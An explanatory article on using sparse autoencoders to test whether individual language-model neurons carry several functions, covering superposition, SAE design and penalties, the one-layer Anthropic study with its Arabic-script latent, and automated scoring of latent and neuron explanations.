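# Sparse autoencoders as a test of whether single neurons carry several functions

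## Neurons with several functions and the logic of the sparse autoencoder test

A sparse autoencoder is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activity of a larger one, usually a language model. It rewrites that activity as a sum of a few patterns from a long learned list. The method belongs to mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain a model's behavior by the computations inside it. If each neuron did one describable job, a list of those jobs would explain much of what the network does. But many neurons respond strongly to unrelated kinds of text. Since 2023 researchers have used sparse autoencoders to test whether such neurons really mix several functions, and whether the learned patterns are better units of explanation than neurons.

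### Neurons and the residual stream

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Most current language models are transformers, which turn each token into a vector (a list of numbers) and change that vector layer by layer until they can predict the next token. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) call this vector the residual stream in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. Each layer reads from the stream and adds its output back, so at any depth the stream is the sum of the token's original vector and the outputs of all the layers so far. Attention layers carry information from one token's vector to another's, while multilayer perceptron (MLP) layers work on each token's vector separately. A model's activations are the numbers it computes while processing a particular text, whereas its weights stay fixed once training ends.

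Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write the standard MLP calculation as

MLP(h) = W₂ σ(W₁h + b₁) + b₂

where h is the residual-stream vector. The matrix W₁ turns h into a longer vector, typically four times as long. The function σ then acts on each entry by itself. In the simplest case it is the ReLU, which leaves positive numbers alone and sets negative ones to zero. W₂ brings the result back to the original length so that the layer can add it to the stream. A neuron is one entry of the middle vector, σ(W₁h + b₁). One row of W₁ fixes which inputs make the neuron fire, and one column of W₂ fixes what it adds to the stream when it does.

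The residual stream also has numbered entries, but they are not usually called neurons because σ does not act on them directly. An engineer could rotate the residual stream, replacing every vector h with a rotated copy, and adjust every matrix that reads from the stream or writes to it. The model would compute exactly the same function, although entry number 7 would now hold a blend of many old entries. Rotating the middle vector can change the result, because σ treats each entry separately. For example, the ReLU turns the pair (1, −1) into (1, 0). If the pair is first rotated by 45 degrees, it becomes (1.41, 0), which the ReLU leaves unchanged, and rotating back gives (1, −1) instead of (1, 0). *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) calls axes that matter to the computation in this way a privileged basis, and typically reserves the word "neuron" for them. The gated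 MLP layers in many newer models also have a privileged basis, because they multiply two vectors entry by entry.

In practice, some coordinates of the residual stream stand out more than the argument implies. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, examined a 200-million-parameter model and found that in a typical layer 20 to 60 of the stream's 1,280 coordinates reached extreme values. They ruled out the normalisation step as the cause, found strong evidence against rounding error, and provisionally attributed the extreme values to Adam, the training algorithm, which rescales its updates one coordinate at a time. However, models trained with random rotations built into the stream performed essentially as well as those without them. This suggests that the computation does not need some coordinates to stand out, so asking what a single coordinate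 does is still a poor question.

### Polysemantic neurons

A privileged basis makes features more likely to line up with neurons but does not guarantee it. A feature here means a property of the input that the model represents, such as "this text is in French". Researchers call a neuron monosemantic if it responds to one coherent thing and polysemantic if it responds to several unrelated things.

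The classic example of a polysemantic neuron is a unit in Inception v1, an image classifier, that responds to both the faces of cats and the fronts of cars. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) found a similar neuron in a small language model. It fires on academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests (the messages a browser sends to ask for a web page) and Korean text.

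*Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) limits the term "polysemantic" to neurons that respond to many different *unrelated* features. A neuron that fires on both Spanish and Portuguese may not qualify, because it may simply detect Iberian languages. People judge which features are unrelated, and a property that looks like a jumble to a reader could still be a single useful category for predicting text. Barez and colleagues use a stricter definition, under which a neuron is polysemantic only if it activates strongly for two distinct concepts and changing those activations also changes the model's behaviour on both. The stricter definition is the one that fits the phrase "several functions", since a neuron can respond to a kind of text without having any important effect on the model's behaviour there.

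### Superposition

The leading explanation of polysemantic neurons is superposition, the hypothesis that a network stores more features than it has dimensions by giving each feature its own direction in activation space. A space of n dimensions holds only n directions at right angles to one another, but the number of directions that are *nearly* at right angles grows exponentially with n. Using these directions causes interference, meaning that when one feature is active, every feature whose direction overlaps with it looks slightly active too.

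Elhage and colleagues showed that small toy models can represent more features than they have dimensions when the features are rare. They trained networks to compress five artificial features of unequal importance into two dimensions and recover them with a ReLU. When the features were nearly always present, the network gave each of the two most important features its own dimension and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, the network kept four, arranged as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it kept all five, arranged as a pentagon.

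*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) works through an even smaller case that shows the trade-off explicitly. Two features f₁ and f₂ each equal 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, and the network has only one number in which to store them. If it stores h = f₁ − f₂, then ReLU(h) recovers f₁ and ReLU(−h) recovers f₂, except when both features are present, because h is then 0 and both look absent. That happens with probability p², so the total expected squared error is 2p². A network that stored f₁ faithfully and ignored f₂ would have an error of p. Storing both features therefore gives a lower error whenever p is below one half. For features that occur once in a hundred tokens, the error is 0.0002 when both are stored and 0.01 when only one is.

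If features outnumber neurons, they cannot all have a neuron to themselves, so some neurons must be polysemantic. But neurons can be polysemantic even when features do not outnumber them. Shi and colleagues give a simple counterexample in which two features start out aligned with the two neuron axes and both directions are then rotated by 45 degrees. Each neuron now responds to both features, only because the features sit at an angle to the axes, and the feature directions are still at right angles to each other.

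Bricken and colleagues had hoped to build models without superposition by forcing very few neurons to fire at once. Models in which only one neuron could fire had no superposition, but their neurons were still polysemantic. A model with a single on-off neuron and four features, A, B, C and D, shows why. Exactly one feature is present each time, all four are equally common, and each calls for a different next token. Language models train on cross-entropy loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct token.

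- If the neuron fires on A alone, the model predicts A's token with certainty a quarter of the time, at no loss. In the other three quarters it must spread its bet over three tokens, at a loss of ln 3. The average is ¾ ln 3, about 0.82.
- If the neuron fires on both A and B, the model always faces a choice between two tokens, and its loss is ln 2, about 0.69.

A neuron that responds to several features predicts better than a neuron that responds to only one, because splitting the possibilities in half gives more information than picking out one of them. Training on next-token prediction can therefore favour neurons with several functions even when the network has enough neurons to give each feature its own.

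Barez and colleagues conclude that superposition in large language models is still a hypothesis. They note that polysemanticity can have other causes, and that methods like the sparse autoencoder can find interpretable features even where there is no superposition. So neither a polysemantic neuron nor a set of interpretable features proves superposition.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

Let x be the vector of neuron activations in one MLP layer on one token. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) passes x through a hidden layer of its own and tries to reproduce it at the other end. To keep the two networks apart, the hidden units of the SAE have the name latents, and "neuron" always means a unit of the language model. In the version that Bricken and colleagues trained, the calculation has two steps:

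f(x) = ReLU(W(x − b) + c)

x̂ = b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₘdₘ

The first line is the encoder. Each latent i has an encoder vector, one row of W, which determines when the latent fires and how strongly (fᵢ). The second line is the decoder. Each latent also has a decoder vector dᵢ, a direction in the space of neurons, and adds fᵢdᵢ to the reconstruction x̂. The vectors b and c are learned constants. The number of latents, m, is the SAE's width. Researchers usually make it several times larger than the number of neurons, because superposition would mean there are more features than neurons.

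Training adjusts all these numbers to minimise, on average over a great many tokens,

‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + fₘ)

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is the L1 penalty, which increases with the latents' activity and is weighted by λ. Without the penalty, if the neuron activations are ReLU outputs, the SAE could reproduce x perfectly by using one latent to copy each neuron. With it, training favors other directions only where they incur a smaller penalty than copies of the neurons. The decoder vectors must all have length 1, because otherwise the SAE could reduce its penalty without becoming any sparser by halving every fᵢ and doubling every dᵢ.

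Two numbers describe the outcome. L0 is the average number of latents active on a token. Explained variance is the share of the variance of x that the reconstruction captures, or one minus the ratio of squared error to variance. Raising λ lowers L0 and usually explained variance too, so each number is hard to interpret without the other.

Charging for L0 itself would be more natural than charging for the sum of the fᵢ, but a count of active latents does not change when a latent's value moves slightly, so it gives gradient-based training nothing to follow. The L1 penalty has a side effect, however. For an activation of length t that points exactly along one latent's decoder vector, the loss is lowest at fᵢ = t − λ/2, so every active latent comes out a little too weak. Later designs limit activity by other means. Shu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders*, list more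 than a dozen, and the experiments on neurons and latents rely mostly on these:

| Design | How it limits activity |
|---|---|
| L1 (or ReLU) | Charges for the summed strength of all active latents |
| TopK | Keeps the k strongest latents on each token and sets the rest to zero |
| BatchTopK | Keeps the strongest latents across a whole batch of tokens, so that k is only the average and a complicated token can use more |
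| JumpReLU | Gives each latent its own learned threshold, below which it outputs zero and above which its value passes unreduced |
| Matryoshka | Trains nested sets of latents, each of which must reconstruct x by itself, so that the smallest set has to cover the most general patterns |

A transcoder is similar to an SAE, but it predicts the MLP layer's output from the layer's input instead of reproducing a vector. It does this through a wide, sparse hidden layer whose latents replace the neurons, whereas an SAE's latents describe them.

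All of these encoders are simple. No efficient general method is known for finding exactly the sparsest combination of directions that adds up to a given vector. Bricken and colleagues also kept their encoder simple because a powerful search might find patterns in the activations that the language model itself cannot detect. An encoder with one matrix and one ReLU is about as strong as an MLP layer, so a later layer of the model could plausibly extract whatever the encoder can extract from the activations.

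### What the penalty rewards

A layer of two neurons can show both the strength of the method and its main weakness. Suppose the SAE has three latents, with decoder vectors A = (1, 0), B = (0, 1) and C = (0.71, 0.71), all of length 1. A and B each match a single neuron, and C is a diagonal direction that uses both. The SAE can represent the activation (0.71, 0.71) as C at strength 1, with an L1 penalty of 1, or as A and B together at strength 0.71 each, with a penalty of 1.41. Both reproduce the activation exactly, so training favors C because its penalty is lower. The same holds in general. Unit vectors with positive coefficients can add up to a vector of length 1 only if the coefficients sum to at least 1, so a single latent that points straight at an activation always gives the lowest possible penalty.

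If the language model really has a feature along the diagonal, the SAE has found something that nobody could have seen by looking at either neuron alone. But suppose the model has no such feature, and neurons 1 and 2 detect different things that often occur in the same place, as brackets and semicolons do in computer code. Whenever both neurons fire at strength 1, the activation is (1, 1). The sparsity penalty is 2 if the SAE represents this activation with A and B, but only 1.41 if it uses C alone. An SAE with a spare latent therefore lowers its loss by adding C, even though C matches no feature of the model.

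The encoder can implement this. With on-off neurons x₁ and x₂, latent A can compute ReLU(x₁ − x₂), latent B can compute ReLU(x₂ − x₁), and latent C can compute 1.41 × ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1). Each neuron firing alone then activates only its own latent, both firing together activate only C, and the reconstruction is perfect in every case. Latent A is now inactive on some inputs where neuron 1 is serving its ordinary function, a kind of gap that researchers call absorption. TopK also favors this solution, since C takes up one of the k places where A and B would take up two. The number of latents limits how often this happens, because a latent for an invented combination has to reduce the loss more than it could elsewhere. Pairs that often fire together are therefore the most likely to get one.

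Elhage and colleagues had already met the conceptual half of this problem when they tried to define a feature. They wrote that "cat" and "car" seem to be features, while "cat + car" seems to be a mixture of features, although all of them are directions. The activations of one layer do not distinguish a feature from a mixture. The layer's output does not either, because W₂ acts linearly. The effect of C on the residual stream is exactly the effect of 0.71 A plus the effect of 0.71 B. Only something later in the model, such as a neuron that fires on the combination but not on its parts, could show that the model treats C as a unit.

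### Reading a neuron against the latents

The SAE's reconstruction is a vector with one entry for each neuron, and taking it one entry at a time gives an account of a single neuron. For neuron j,

xⱼ ≈ bⱼ + f₁d₁ⱼ + f₂d₂ⱼ + … + fₘdₘⱼ

where dᵢⱼ is the entry for neuron j in the decoder vector of latent i. The neuron's activation is approximately a constant plus a contribution from each active latent, and each contribution is the latent's strength times its decoder entry for that neuron.

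Suppose a neuron has a constant of 0.1. On Korean text, a "Korean" latent fires at 5 and its entry for this neuron is 0.6, so it contributes 3.0 and the neuron's activation should be about 3.1. On reference lists, a "citation" latent fires at 4 with an entry of 0.5, so it contributes 2.0 and the activation should be about 2.1. If the neuron's real activations match these sums, and no single latent is responsible in both places, the SAE has split the neuron's activity into two parts with separate causes. This would count as evidence of several functions if different latents account for most of the neuron's activation on different texts, the texts are unrelated, and the sum is close to the neuron's true value. The accuracy of the sum has to be checked for this neuron separately, because an SAE can explain much of the variance in a layer by reconstructing the neurons that vary most, while reconstructing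 one that varies little badly. An intervention is also needed to show that the neuron has these functions and doesn't just respond to these texts. Subtracting the Korean contribution from the neuron should harm the model's predictions on Korean text but not on citations.

Finding several latents that involve the neuron is not evidence that it has several functions. The squared entries of each decoder vector sum to 1, so in an SAE with eight times as many latents as neurons, the squared entries for each neuron sum to 8 on average. Since no squared entry can exceed 1, neurons must appear in at least eight latents on average, whatever they do. The useful evidence is how large the contributions are and on which texts they occur.

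If one latent supplies nearly all of a neuron's activation everywhere, the SAE has in effect copied the neuron, and there is no sign that the neuron has more than one function. If several latents respond to closely related texts, such as one for each of several Slavic languages, the neuron may have one broad function that the SAE has split. Large positive and negative contributions that cancel are harder to interpret, because the neuron may barely activate on text to which the decoder entries seem to tie it. Bricken and colleagues met a similar problem when they looked for the neuron most like a given latent. Choosing the neuron with the largest decoder entry sometimes gave the wrong one. Choosing the neuron whose activations correlated best with the latent's over many tokens was more reliable, perhaps because neurons differ in the scale of their activations.

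### Three claims

Work on sparse autoencoders supports three claims that are easy to confuse. The first is that a neuron has several functions. The second is that the directions the autoencoder learns are easier to interpret than neurons. The third and strongest is that the model computes with those directions, so describing them explains how the model works and doesn't just summarise its activity.

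They do not always occur together. The on-off neuron with four features has two functions, since it fires for A and for B, but no SAE could separate them because the neuron's activation is the same in both cases. With the two neurons that happen to fire together, the invented latent C may have a clear description, "code with brackets and semicolons", even though each neuron has only one function and the model may never use the combination. After the 45-degree rotation, the neurons are mixed and the learned directions are clean, although there is no superposition.

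Each claim also needs its own kind of evidence. The claim that a neuron has several functions requires examining its activity and its effects on unrelated texts. The claim that learned directions are easier to interpret is a comparison, so it requires applying the same measure to latents and neurons. The claim about the model's own computation requires interventions, and even those may not be enough. Shi and colleagues place claims about features on a six-level scale, from a feature's presence in the activations to an account that correctly predicts the model's behaviour in situations it was not fitted to. Replacing a layer's activations with the SAE's reconstruction without disturbing the model's behaviour reaches only the fourth level, because a good substitute may work differently from the original. Changing one feature and seeing behaviour change through the expected pathway reaches the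 fifth. Bricken and colleagues, whose SAEs produced the first detailed evidence on these questions, left open whether models are in some fundamental sense made of features or whether features are a convenient description after the fact.

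## The first full test on a layer of 512 neurons

Bricken and colleagues, at the AI company Anthropic, published their test in October 2023. Other researchers had already tried sparse autoencoders on small transformers, including Sharkey and colleagues, whose interim reports also covered a one-layer model. The Anthropic team took a few latents and checked in detail what text makes each one fire, how it changes the model's predictions, and whether any single neuron does the same thing.

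### The model and its autoencoders

The language model has one attention layer and one MLP layer of 512 ReLU neurons, and its residual stream is only 128 numbers long. The team trained it on 100 billion tokens from the Pile, a public collection of text. They used that much data for such a small model because they hoped long training would produce cleaner representations. They also wanted a single layer because only a normalization step and one matrix come after the MLP layer adds its output to the stream. The matrix turns the stream into logits, the scores from which the model computes the probability of each possible next token. A neuron or a latent therefore raises or lowers each token's logit almost in proportion to its own activation, and researchers can calculate the effect from the weights.

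The team ran the model on 40 million passages, recorded the neuron activations on 250 tokens from each, and shuffled the resulting 10 billion vectors. They trained each SAE on about 8 billion of them. The SAEs ranged in width from 512 latents, one per neuron, to 131,072. Most of the paper concerns an SAE with 4,096 latents. On a sample of 100 million tokens, 168 of these latents never fired and another 292 fired less than once per million tokens. The team analyzed only the remaining 3,636.

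The team deliberately chose a weak method, the SAE, for this job. The task is a case of dictionary learning, which means writing many vectors as sparse sums of entries from one shared list. The established algorithms typically search for a good combination separately for each vector. The team tried several of them and ran into serious overfitting. An SAE computes all its latent values in one pass, which makes it practical to train on billions of vectors, and the latents looked sharper and easier to interpret with more training data. The team also chose it because they worried that a stronger search would find patterns the language model itself could not access. The drawback is that they can conclude little when the SAE misses a property, because the model may still represent it in a form the encoder is too simple to detect.

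The team had no single metric for whether an SAE had worked. They first looked for the SAE that described the activations with the least total information, but this quantity did not track how interpretable the latents seemed. They then read latents by hand and combined their impressions with the reconstruction error, statistics on how often latents fire, and results from toy models with known features. Their own judgments of interpretability therefore shaped the method before they measured interpretability formally.

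### A latent for Arabic script

One of the latents, number 3450, fires on Arabic, Farsi, Urdu and perhaps other languages written in Arabic script. To check this description, the team needed a measure of "Arabic script" that did not depend on the SAE. Unicode, the standard that gives every character a number, keeps Arabic characters in their own blocks, so a program can recognize them easily. The team gave each string of text s the score

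log [ P(s | Arabic script) / P(s) ]

which by Bayes' rule equals log [ P(Arabic script | s) / P(Arabic script) ]. They set P(Arabic script | s) to 1 if every character in the string was Arabic and to 10⁻¹⁰ if any was not. Arabic script makes up about 0.13% of the training tokens, so with natural logarithms the two scores come to roughly 6.6 and −16.4. Some tokens hold only part of a character. For these the team sampled occurrences and counted how often they belonged to Arabic text. A token's final score is the highest score of any string that ends with it.

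The first check was specificity, meaning how often the text is really Arabic when the latent fires. The answer is 81% of the time, about 600 times the rate for tokens picked at random. The figure depends heavily on strength, rising from 25% where the latent is barely active to 98% where its activation is above 5. Bricken (2025), in *Sparse Representations in Artificial and Biological Neural Networks*, a doctoral dissertation that reprints the study, gives three possible reasons for the weak end:

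- The score may be wrong, since Arabic text also contains spaces, line breaks and punctuation from outside the Arabic blocks.
- The language model may itself be unsure which script it is reading.
- The SAE may have too few latents, so that features without a latent of their own appear as faint activity in many others.

The third possibility would mean that the latent is itself slightly polysemantic, and the experiment does not rule it out. But weak activations matter less for this model's predictions, because a latent's effect on the logits is nearly proportional to its activation. When the team weighted each activation by its strength, Arabic text accounted for most of the total.

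Sensitivity measures how often latent 3450 fires when the text is Arabic, and it has regular gaps. The latent stayed silent on five examples of the prefix "al-", the Arabic counterpart of "the", and a different latent fired on them instead. When the tokenizer splits an Arabic character in two, latent 3450 fires only on the second piece, and a third latent fires on the first. Over 40 million tokens, the correlation between latent 3450 and the score (counting only scores above zero) was 0.74. "Arabic script" accurately describes the text on which the latent fires, but the label is too broad because the SAE has divided the script among at least four latents. Later researchers studied such divisions under the names splitting and absorption.

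The team then calculated the latent's effect on every token's logit by multiplying its decoder vector by the weights that follow it. Most effects were close to zero, but a small, separate group of tokens received a clear boost. These were Arabic characters or the byte tokens that begin them. Setting the latent to zero, by subtracting its contribution from the neuron activations, made the model worse at predicting Arabic tokens. The only tokens that became more likely were punctuation marks that Arabic shares with other scripts. The team also gave the model the numbers from 1 to 10 while holding the latent at the highest value they had observed. The model produced Arabic text instead of continuing to count.

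These results are stronger evidence than the activations alone. The SAE's training used neither the model's output nor the weights that produce it, so nothing in that training forced a latent that fires on Arabic to raise the probability of Arabic. The direction clearly matters to how this model predicts Arabic text. It is harder to say whether the model uses it as a single unit, because the path from the neurons to the logits is almost linear, and an intervention on a blend of two features would look just as orderly. A one-layer model also has no later neurons that could respond differently to a single feature and a blend.

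The team also trained a second transformer that differed from the first only in its random starting weights, and trained an SAE on it. One of the new latents matched latent 3450 with a correlation of 0.91, so the latent is not an accident of one training run. But both models learned from the Pile, so the match could reflect that dataset rather than how transformers work in general.

### The nearest neuron

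An SAE can copy a neuron, so the team checked in three ways whether latent 3450 merely copied one that already responded cleanly to Arabic script. They searched the 20 strongest examples for every neuron and found only one example in Arabic script. The same neuron's other examples were 18 English passages and one Cyrillic. They then examined the latent's decoder vector and found 27 neurons with entries of at least 0.1 in absolute value, the largest three of which were negative. Finally, they found that the neuron whose activations correlated best with the latent's was neuron 489, which responds to a mixture of non-English languages. Arabic accounts for only a small part of its activity, and the tokens it promotes most include Russian and Korean ones.

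The team repeated the analysis for three other latents. One fires on DNA sequences, one on base64 (a way of writing computer data as letters and digits), and one on Hebrew.

| Latent | Correlation with the outside measure | Nearest neuron | What activates that neuron | Best match in the second model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic script | 0.74 | 489 | A mixture of non-English languages | 0.91 |
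| DNA | 0.80 | 67 | Mostly text other than DNA | 0.92 |
| Base64 | 0.38 | 470 | Base64, but also code, HTML labels and parts of URLs | 0.85 |
| Hebrew | 0.55 | 489 | A mixture of non-English languages | 0.92 |

The low figure for base64 seems to come mostly from the measure, which also counts hexadecimal strings, although these have a latent of their own. The DNA measure is too narrow, because it excludes sequences with spaces between the triplets, and the latent correctly fires on those.

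The case that these four latents are not copies of neurons is convincing, but it is less informative about what the neurons do. The Hebrew latent's correlation with neuron 489 is only 0.1, which rules out a neuron devoted to Hebrew but not one with Hebrew among its many functions. Suppose that both units are simply on or off, that the latent fires on a small share p of tokens, and that the neuron fires on all of those tokens and on others, making a share q in total. If q is also small, their correlation is about √(p/q). A neuron that fires on every Hebrew token, and on 99 other tokens for each of them, would then have a correlation of about 0.1 with the latent.

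Neuron 489 is also a doubtful example of a neuron with several functions. Text that is not in English is a coherent category, so a neuron that detects it and promotes foreign tokens could have one broad function. Bricken and colleagues suggest that languages are natural candidates for sharing a neuron, since a passage is rarely in two of them at once. The neuron that fires on academic citations and Korean text, among other things, is much harder to explain by a single function. But the paper describes that neuron by the texts that activate it, while the stricter definition of Barez and colleagues requires effects on behavior.

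If a neuron in this model has several functions, it must perform them all with a single output. Its column of W₂ is fixed, so neuron 489 promotes Russian tokens even when Korean text activates it, and other parts of the model must compensate. Anthropic's announcement of the work, *Decomposing language models into understandable components*, claims too broadly that individual neurons lack "consistent relationships to network behavior". In a one-layer model, a neuron pushes the logits in nearly the same direction every time it fires, although the texts that activate it vary.

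The four latents were picked because their subjects are easy to measure, so they cannot show how common such cases are. Neel Nanda, a researcher outside Anthropic, provided a broader count in *Open Source Replication & Commentary on Anthropic's Dictionary Learning Paper* (2023). He trained an SAE on another one-layer model, whose neurons use GELU, a smoothed version of the ReLU. According to the summary that Bricken and colleagues published with their paper, a single neuron explained the decoder vector well for 4% of his latents, and two to ten neurons did so for another 4%. The other 92% drew on many neurons. Many of his latents were interpretable, but more than half fired on fewer than one token in 10,000, and nearly all of these shared one encoder direction that he could not interpret.

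Nanda found the spread over many neurons surprising because it leaves the layer's computation unexplained. A neuron for French could work in a fairly simple way, by adding up evidence that the text is French and firing once the total passes a threshold. But the nonlinearity acts on each neuron separately, and there is no equally simple account of how dozens of separate thresholds together produce a clean signal for Arabic. An SAE can find that signal without showing how the layer computes it.

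### Human ratings of latents and neurons

To find out whether typical latents were easier to interpret than neurons, the team had one of the authors, Adam Jermyn, rate a random sample without knowing which units were which. The sample contained 162 latents and neurons in total. Many neurons look monosemantic if one reads only the examples that activate them most, so the team divided each unit's activation range into 11 equal intervals and drew examples from across it. Jermyn rated 412 intervals, two or three per unit on average. For each he formed an interpretation and gave points on this scale:

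| Item | Points |
|---|---|
| Confidence in the interpretation | 0–3 |
| Fit with the tokens on which the unit fires strongly | 0–5 |
| Fit with the tokens that the unit promotes | 0–3 |
| If some promoted tokens do not fit, whether their effects are clearly separate in size from those that do | 0–1 |
| Specificity of the interpretation | 0–3 |

The maximum score is 14, because a unit with full marks for promoted tokens cannot earn the extra point. The team regarded scores above 8 as quite interpretable. The median score was 12 for latents and 0 for neurons. At least half of the neuron ratings were therefore the lowest possible score, which the team took to mean that Jermyn could not form even a hypothesis. Latents also did better in a larger comparison that used explanations written by a language model.

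The gap is so wide that the usual worries about a small study matter less. The only rater was an author, and he may sometimes have recognized the neurons despite the blinding because they fire far more often. On randomly chosen text, 54% of neuron activations were zero, compared with 88% for latents. The team had also removed the very rare latents beforehand, almost none of which made sense to them, but these were only about 7% of the latents that ever fired, too few to move the median far. The choice of examples may have helped the latents somewhat more. Bricken notes that some latents fit their interpretation over the top 60% of their activation range but quickly became less clear below that. Because most of a latent's activations are weak, sampling from equal intervals of the range gives the strong, clear ones more weight than their numbers justify.

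The ratings support the claim that latents are easier to interpret than neurons, but they are poor evidence that the neurons have several functions, because the scale allows only one interpretation per unit. A neuron with two clear functions would lose points for not fitting either description, and a neuron with no describable function would also score badly, so a score of zero does not distinguish between them. To tell them apart, a rater would need to be able to list two or more functions for a neuron and test each one separately.

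### How much of the layer the latents recover

Clear latents could still leave out most of what the layer does. To measure this, the team replaced the neuron activations with the SAE's reconstruction and let the model continue to its prediction. They compared the resulting loss with the loss of the intact model and with the loss when all 512 neurons were set to zero:

recovered share = (loss with zeros − loss with the SAE) / (loss with zeros − loss of the intact model)

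The SAE with 4,096 latents recovered 79%, meaning its reconstruction did 21% as much damage as removing the layer. One of the SAEs with 131,072 latents recovered 94.5%.

These percentages are overestimates, as the team acknowledge, because setting every neuron to zero puts the model in a state that never occurred in training, so the comparison starts from an unusually bad loss. In informal experiments, they reached similarly high percentages by training a new transformer from scratch with a small MLP layer. Much of the layer's measured contribution must therefore be easy to reproduce, and the missing 21% may contain a disproportionate share of what is hard. The team expect each further gain in recovered loss to require more and more latents.

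Recovered loss also doesn't measure how well anyone understands the latents. An SAE that copied all 512 neurons would recover 100% and explain nothing. The 79% includes the contributions of latents that nobody could interpret and of weak activations that fit their labels poorly, so it is an upper limit, on this measure, on how much of the layer the interpretable latents account for. Because the figure is an average over the whole layer, a given neuron could also have a function that the SAE misses entirely, and a search through the latents would then make that neuron look simpler than it is.

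Bricken and colleagues kept finding new interpretable latents as they widened the SAE, and concluded that 512 neurons can represent tens of thousands of features. That number is less certain than the findings about individual latents, because a wider SAE often replaces one general latent with several narrow ones. The 131,072-latent SAE may therefore be describing the same activity in finer detail.

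The study also left open whether any of this would hold in a larger model. The near-linear path to the logits, which made the latents' effects easy to calculate, also makes features more likely to be directions in this model than in a deep one. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, first released in 2024, Templeton et al. (2026) trained SAEs with up to 34 million latents on Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model. They found interpretable latents that responded to the same concept in several languages and in images, and they could use latents to steer the model's behavior. These results show that the method works at scale. But the SAEs take their input from the residual stream at the middle of the model, where the coordinates are not neurons, so their latents, unlike those of the 512-neuron layer, do not split the activation of any MLP neuron into parts.

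## Scoring latents and neurons by how well they can be explained

Adam Jermyn's ratings covered only 162 latents and neurons, while the largest SAEs have millions of latents. To score units on that scale, researchers use language models in place of human readers. One model reads text on which a unit fires and writes a description of what the unit responds to. A second model uses only the description to predict where the unit fires in other text. The accuracy of these predictions is the unit's explanation score. The procedure needs only a record of activations, so it works the same way for latents and neurons.

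Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), at OpenAI, introduced this procedure in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*. They had GPT-4 describe and score every neuron in GPT-2. Templeton and colleagues later used a similar approach on the latents of Claude 3 Sonnet.

### From firing examples to a score

Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, applied the procedure to SAEs in four steps:

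1. They ran the model on 50,000 passages of 64 tokens and recorded the unit's activation on each token, rescaled to whole numbers from 0 to 10.
2. They took the 20 passages with the highest activations, showed five of them to GPT-4 with the activations marked, and asked it to explain when the unit fires.
3. They gave the explanation to GPT-3.5 with five other high-scoring passages and five random ones, and asked it to predict the activation on every token.
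4. They calculated the correlation between the predicted activations s and the true activations a:

r = Σ(s − s̄)(a − ā) / √[Σ(s − s̄)² · Σ(a − ā)²]

The score is 1 if the predictions rise and fall in exact proportion to the true activations, and about 0 if the two have no linear relation. Even a sensible description often gets a low score. The first five latents in one of their SAEs scored 0.33, −0.11, 0.55, 0.57 and 0.19. The description that scored 0.55 was about the letter W and words beginning with it, while "legal terms and court case references" scored only 0.19. Each score is calculated from only 640 tokens of test text.

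This kind of test is called simulation because the second model has to imitate the unit token by token. In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) proposed tests that take less compute and require only yes-or-no answers. They reasoned that because SAE latents rarely fire, most of the variation in a latent's activity is between firing and not firing, so a good description should mainly distinguish these two cases.

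| Test | What the scoring model sees besides the description | What it has to answer |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Plain passages | How strongly does the unit fire on each token? |
| Detection | Plain passages | Does the unit fire anywhere in this passage? |
| Fuzzing | Passages with some tokens marked | Are the marked tokens ones that fit the description? |

For detection and fuzzing, the score is usually the share of correct answers, and guessing gives about 0.5 when half the examples are positive. Paulo and colleagues estimated that scoring 100,000 latents with the open model Llama 3.1 70B would cost $588 by detection, $676 by fuzzing and $3,600 by the cheaper form of simulation. They also asked people to judge how well 81 descriptions fitted the text. Fuzzing scores correlated best with these judgments (rank correlation 0.69), followed by simulation (0.60) and detection (0.59).

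The same description can score very differently on different tests. One latent, described as firing on verbs that link a subject to further information, scored 0.90 on fuzzing, because the scorer could see that a marked "is" fitted the description. It scored only 0.43 on detection, because such verbs occur in almost any passage. Another latent, described as firing on web addresses with query parameters, scored 0.97 on fuzzing but 0.19 on simulation, where the scorer had to work out which part of the address activates it. Scores from different tests are therefore not comparable, and even within one test, scores depend on the details of the setup. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) concludes in its subtitle that "Pipeline Choices Dominate Autointerpretability Score Variance".

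### Choosing the test examples

The choice of examples has the most direct effect on the comparison between latents and neurons. Rating units by their strongest examples alone can make a polysemantic neuron look monosemantic, so Bricken and colleagues avoided it. Suppose a neuron fires at strength 10 on citations, which make up 1% of tokens, and at strength 4 on Korean text, which makes up 3%. Its strongest examples are all citations, so its description is "academic citations" and the scoring model predicts 10 on citations and 0 elsewhere.

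If half of the test tokens are citations and the other half are random, the correlation is above 0.99, even though the description misses three quarters of the tokens on which the neuron fires. Testing on random tokens alone lowers the correlation only to 0.82, because the strongest activations have the most influence on it. A detection test would show the problem much more clearly if it used equal numbers of firing and non-firing examples and drew the firing ones from the neuron's whole range of activations. The scorer would be right about every non-firing example but only a quarter of the firing ones, for a score of 0.625.

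Paulo and colleagues measured how the choice of examples affects descriptions of real latents. They tested every description on 100 firing examples, ten from each tenth of the latent's activation range, and 100 non-firing ones. Descriptions based only on the strongest examples had a median fuzzing score of 0.73, compared with 0.77 for those based on examples from the whole range. One latent seemed to be about buffers, in the sense of things that separate or protect, when judged by its strongest examples alone. The full range also included "buff" and the television character Buffy, and a description that covered them raised the detection score from 0.74 to 0.93. But wider sampling can also hide a pattern. For a latent about food and leftovers, a description based on the strongest examples scored 0.89 on detection, while a vague one about prepositions and articles, based on random firing examples,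 scored 0.54.

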